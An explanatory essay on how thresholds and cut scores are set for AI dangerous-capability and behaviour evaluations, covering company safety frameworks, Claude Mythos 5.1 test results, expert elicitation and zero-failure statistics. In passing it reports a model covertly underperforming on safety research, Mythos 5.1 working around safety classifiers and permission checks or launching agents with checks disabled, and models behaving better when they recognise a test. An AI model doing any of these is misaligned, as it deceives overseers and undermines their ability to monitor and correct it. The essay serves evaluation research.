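The width of this band depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a model with a given score has the capability. Suppose that missing a real capability carries a loss of 100, adding unnecessary safeguards a loss of 1, and an investigation that settles the question a loss of 0.2. Calling the capability absent has an expected loss of 100*p*, which is less than 0.2 only if *p* is below 0.2 percent. Calling it present has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, which is less than 0.2 only if *p* is above 80 percent.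 Between those two values, investigating has the lowest expected loss. The numbers are invented, but the band will be wide whenever missing a dangerous capability is far worse than adding unnecessary safeguards.

The thresholds for ruling a dangerous capability out and for ruling it in often need different tests. To rule it out, evaluators need a task that every dangerous model could do, so that failure shows a model is safe. To rule it in, they need a task that only a dangerous model could do. A quiz about viruses may be good enough to rule a capability out, but a perfect score doesn't show that a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

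In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had a "Critical" level of hacking ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this, but it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training. Treating "not ruled out" as a reason to act is sensible when missing a danger could do so much harm.

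### Thresholds in words

The best-known company frameworks describe most of their thresholds in words. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain and use such a weapon. It crosses the novel-weapons threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few specialists in the world who could design a new weapon. Footnotes explain that "few" might mean hundreds, that the team might have millions of dollars, and that the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The policy's other thresholds concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

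OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, one of which is biology and chemistry. It distinguishes a High level, at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from a Critical level, at which it could open up new ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels. The original version relied on "early warning evaluations" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2024). In April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels in some domains (Google DeepMind, 2025, updated post).

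In standard-setting terms, these are performance standards without cut scores. The companies also set the standards for their own products. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, the board approves them, and the same two officers decide whether each risk assessment is adequate. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

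Anthropic's policy used to be more specific. Under the 2023 version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if it could not adopt adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level. The policy also required a sixfold safety buffer in testing. In 2024, Anthropic dropped the buffer because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large it should be, and replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. A rewrite in February 2026 put less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of a system card (the report a company publishes about a new model).

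A company that decides case by case, after seeing the results, can more easily reach the conclusion it wants, though dropping a numerical threshold that nobody can justify is reasonable.

### Claude Mythos 5.1's scores

Anthropic still sets numerical thresholds for single tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls them benchmarks of notable capability.

| Test | Threshold | Basis | Result |
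|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | Anthropic's choice | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 | Experts' average score | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA orders that get past safety screening | All five criteria for all ten pathogens, with at least one method | Anthropic's choice | One pathogen |
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their function | Above the 75th percentile of people | 57 skilled participants | Exceeded |
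| Predicting which virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Software baseline | Exceeded |

The first three tests concern known weapons, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the known-weapons threshold. The RNA and virus-shell tests concern novel weapons. The model exceeded the threshold on each of these two tests, and one of its eight runs at predicting RNA function beat the best human participant. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold.

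This conclusion is consistent with the purpose of the tests, which measure skills that Anthropic describes as necessary but not sufficient for designing a novel weapon. A low score can therefore rule out that capability, but a model could score high without having it. Once a model passes, the test is of little further use, and the decision depends on human experts.

Anthropic asked specialists to plan attacks with the model's help and rate how much it had contributed, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. None of the experts has ever given a model a 4. They also found that this model made overoptimistic plans, made mistakes that only an expert would notice,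 and rarely had new ideas.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Claude Mythos 5.2, the next model in the series, does not cross the novel-weapons threshold, but he reasonably asks what score would have crossed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a score of 5 would have changed the decision.

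Anthropic could use its existing rating scale for this, because a rating of 4 describes almost exactly what the novel-weapons threshold requires. Before testing, it could announce that the threshold counts as crossed if, for example, a quarter of the experts give a 4. The panel would need more than its current three chemists, whose ratings of 0, 3 and 3 are too few for a stable result.

Deciding in advance what a score means would also help with a test of covert influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears too easy for current models and uses simulated targets instead of people. Both reasons are good, but the second applied before the model was tested. If a high score can't count as evidence of danger, the developer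 should say so before anyone knows the score.

### A threshold for the pace of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes numbers. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The company also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is the probable cause. At double speed, one year brings two years' worth of progress, so if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold. Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

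Anthropic chose this level by judgement, to mark the point at which AI begins to accelerate its own development. It admits that the idea has been difficult to put into practice, and it revised the wording in April and July 2026. The July version clarifies that the threshold is met only if actual progress is faster than before. If progress continues at its old speed but would be only half as fast without AI tools, the threshold is not met.

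In September Anthropic found no sustained doubling for Mythos 5.1, and three weeks later it reached the same conclusion for Claude Opus 5.5 (*System Card*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that in early November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

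The announcements that followed seem to conflict. In its November 9 system card, Anthropic did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold. A day later, it stated in a financial filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expects of future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Mowshowitz nevertheless rejects the card's conclusion.

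When the estimate is 1.9 but the true figure could be as high as 3, no one can tell whether the true figure is above or below 2. This is why the testing profession asks developers to report the error near a cut score. The factor also fits the July wording only if it compares progress with the past, rather than with what would have happened without AI. But Anthropic declared the threshold met, which counts against the suspicion that it revised the wording to avoid ever meeting it.

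When a model meets the threshold, the policy provides for stronger security and closer monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development, but not an automatic pause. An outside reviewer must also examine any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unless competitors do too.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU

The EU's code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models has a *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers models with "systemic risk". Companies that sign it commit to specifying criteria for when such a risk is acceptable, and to using those criteria to decide whether to continue developing, selling or using the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers have to estimate the probability and severity of each risk and compare the estimates with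 predefined, measurable tiers.

The code thus requires companies to have thresholds but lets them choose the levels. The most demanding requirement is that tiers be measurable. "Can substitute for a world-leading specialist" is measurable only if the company specifies who will judge, on which tasks, and how many judges must agree. The chapter will also often require signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.

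### From benchmark tasks to real-world risk

A test score can be compared with a tier of risk only if someone has worked out how much risk the score represents. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for cyberattacks. Most of them work at SaferAI, a research organization. In their scenario, criminals trick their way into a large company's systems with targeted emails, install malware, and steal data or demand a ransom. The model has six parts, which can be multiplied:

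expected damage per year = criminal groups × attempts per group × P(gaining access) × P(malware works) × P(reaching the goal) × damage per attack

The study covered only the probability that the malware works, which forecasters in another study had put at 25 percent without AI. Murray and colleagues chose five of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, and ordered them by how long the fastest human team had needed, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with help from a model that could solve that task but none harder.

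Seven of the twenty invited experts completed the two-hour online workshop, in two separate groups. For each task, they had 7.5 minutes to read the material and make a first estimate, 5 minutes to discuss it and 2.5 minutes to revise it. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings rather than produce a consensus, but Murray and colleagues still had to discard answers from two experts who had misread the question.

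Overall, the experts estimated that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the probability from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent. A model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. The range is wide largely because the groups disagreed. These are the average final estimates for four of the tasks, from the five experts who gave an estimate for each:

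| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles don't capture, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. With everything else in the scenario unchanged, a model that can solve the 244-minute task would more than double the expected damage according to group A, but raise it by only a third according to group B.

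Discussion widened this disagreement. For that task, the groups' first estimates averaged 52 and 34 percent. The members of each group then moved closer together, while the gap between the groups grew from 18 to 25 points. With only five people this may be chance, but group polarization would have the same effect. A single panel would have produced a much more confident answer, but that answer would have depended on who was invited.

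As in the Bookmark method, the judges work through tasks in order of difficulty. But a Bookmark judge places a marker that leads to a cut score, whereas these experts produced a curve. Someone still has to decide what probability of success is unacceptable before the curve can give a threshold. If the limit is 40 percent, group A's estimates exceed it at the 42-minute task, while group B's are still well below it at the 244-minute task.

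Group A's average also falls back below 40 percent at the 123-minute task, which one expert considered tedious rather than creative and less useful to an attacker. Human solving time therefore doesn't put the tasks in order of danger, and a Bookmark judge would have no clear place to put the marker. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimates with each new task because they knew the tasks were getting harder. Position in the booklet may influence Bookmark judges similarly. Presenting the tasks in random order would reduce this effect.

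Murray and colleagues recognize that more puzzles would not settle the groups' disagreement, and they recommend studies that directly measure how much a model helps people with a realistic version of the task. Such a study could test group B's claim that few criminals would know how to use the model well, for example by giving people with typical skills a model and a harmless practice network.

### Low scores and hidden ability

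A test can rule out a capability only if the model performs as well as it can. Refusals lower the score, but a criminal who gets around the safeguards could still use the model's full ability. Mythos 5.1 tended to refuse many of the tests on biological weapons, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier version without safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or performed below its ability.

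Scores also depend on how much time and preparation a model gets. Models first had two hours for the RNA test. When Anthropic raised the limit to 24 hours and supplied eight graded reports from earlier attempts, Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure. Suppose a rule-out threshold is 20 percent and a model scores 15 percent with a simple prompt. If a better setup would raise its score by half, its true level is 22.5 percent and the evaluators have not ruled anything out. Since 2024, Anthropic has asked testers in its policy to match the effort they expect from real adversaries. This is the right standard, but testers have to guess what adversaries will try.

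A model may also deliberately perform below its ability. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. One way to check for this is to give the model harmless tasks that need the same skills. If it does much better on these, its low score on the dangerous tasks is not evidence that it lacks the ability.

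### What zero failures can show

A behaviour test raises a different statistical problem. Suppose the bank runs its agent 300 times and it never emails a customer. The true rate of forbidden emails could still be above zero. If the rate is *r* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

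(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3 / *n*

If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. If it fails once in 300 trials, that upper limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

The bank has to decide what leak rate it can accept before it knows how many trials to run. If the agent writes 1,000 memos a year, a rate of 1 percent means ten leaks a year. To keep leaks to one every ten years, the bank needs a rate of 0.01 percent, and showing that takes 30,000 trials without a leak.

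Repeating scenarios is an easy way to add trials, but repeats provide less evidence than new scenarios. If 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, they count as only 30 trials and the upper limit is about 10 percent. A grader that misses violations weakens the result further. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 / *n*.

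System cards often compare a model with its predecessors instead of naming an acceptable failure rate. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 describes a slight regression from Claude Opus 5 in overall misaligned behaviour. The summary for Opus 5.5 reports that it gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5. A relative standard like this can miss a gradual decline that a fixed limit would reveal. If each of ten models fails one percentage point more often than the one before, every comparison looks acceptable, but the last model fails ten points more often than the original.

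### Test scenarios and real use

The 3/*n* limit applies to real use only if the trials are a random sample of it, and test scenarios almost never are, because designers write them to provoke particular failures. Such tests may overstate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, and they can't detect failures in unusual situations they leave out. Suppose that in one memo in a thousand the accounts contain the largest customer's email address, and the agent then always writes to it. If no test includes such an address, no number of trials will reveal the problem. Even a random sample of 300 real memos would miss it 74 percent of the time (0.999^300).

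Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that this may be more common than the company believes. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, trials without failures put an upper bound only on its failure rate under observation.

The calculation is different when people want a model to misbehave, because they choose the inputs. If each attempt to get past the safeguards has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker also learns from failures. An evaluation for misuse therefore needs to measure how much effort a successful attack takes, and random trials measure this poorly.

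Records of real use avoid some of these problems. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1's work inside the company and found that in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with those checks disabled. These records are a better basis for estimating how often this happens than a few hundred invented scenarios, but they include only what the monitors caught, and staff may not use the model as customers do. Developers can also use incidents to correct earlier judgements. In August 2026, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

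### Applying standard setting to safety

The practice of documenting expert panels can be applied to safety evaluations with little change. Developers already ask experts to rate their models, so they could also follow the testing Standards in documenting those panels. The SaferAI study is useful largely because it published the individual estimates. Using two panels that have no contact with each other would be especially worthwhile in safety evaluations.

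Cost-weighted cut scores can also be used in safety evaluations, but it would be better for a regulator or another independent body to decide how heavily to weigh a false pass against a false fail. A bank can decide this for itself when it tests an agent that writes memos, because it bears most of the loss from a bad one. If a company wrongly judges a model safe, the public bears most of the harm, whereas the company loses the most from an unnecessary delay.

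Judging borderline cases is much harder in safety evaluations. A credit officer has read many memos that were only just good enough, but no biologist has seen a model that is only just capable of helping to create a pandemic. Experts would have to imagine such a model, and the two SaferAI groups imagined quite different things. Evaluators also can't look for the score that separates models that led to a catastrophe from those that didn't.

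Harmless tasks that need similar skills offer a partial way around this. In an exercise for Mythos 5.1, teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not, and the graders could not reliably tell their plans apart. The exercise could become a version of contrasting groups if it added world-leading specialists and ordinary biologists, both working without the model. Graders would score all the plans without knowing who wrote them, and the cut score would be the threshold for "as good as a world-leading specialist". The threshold would be based on real work, and the company could set it before testing the next model. Someone would still have to judge whether skill at protecting crops is a good guide to skill at making weapons.
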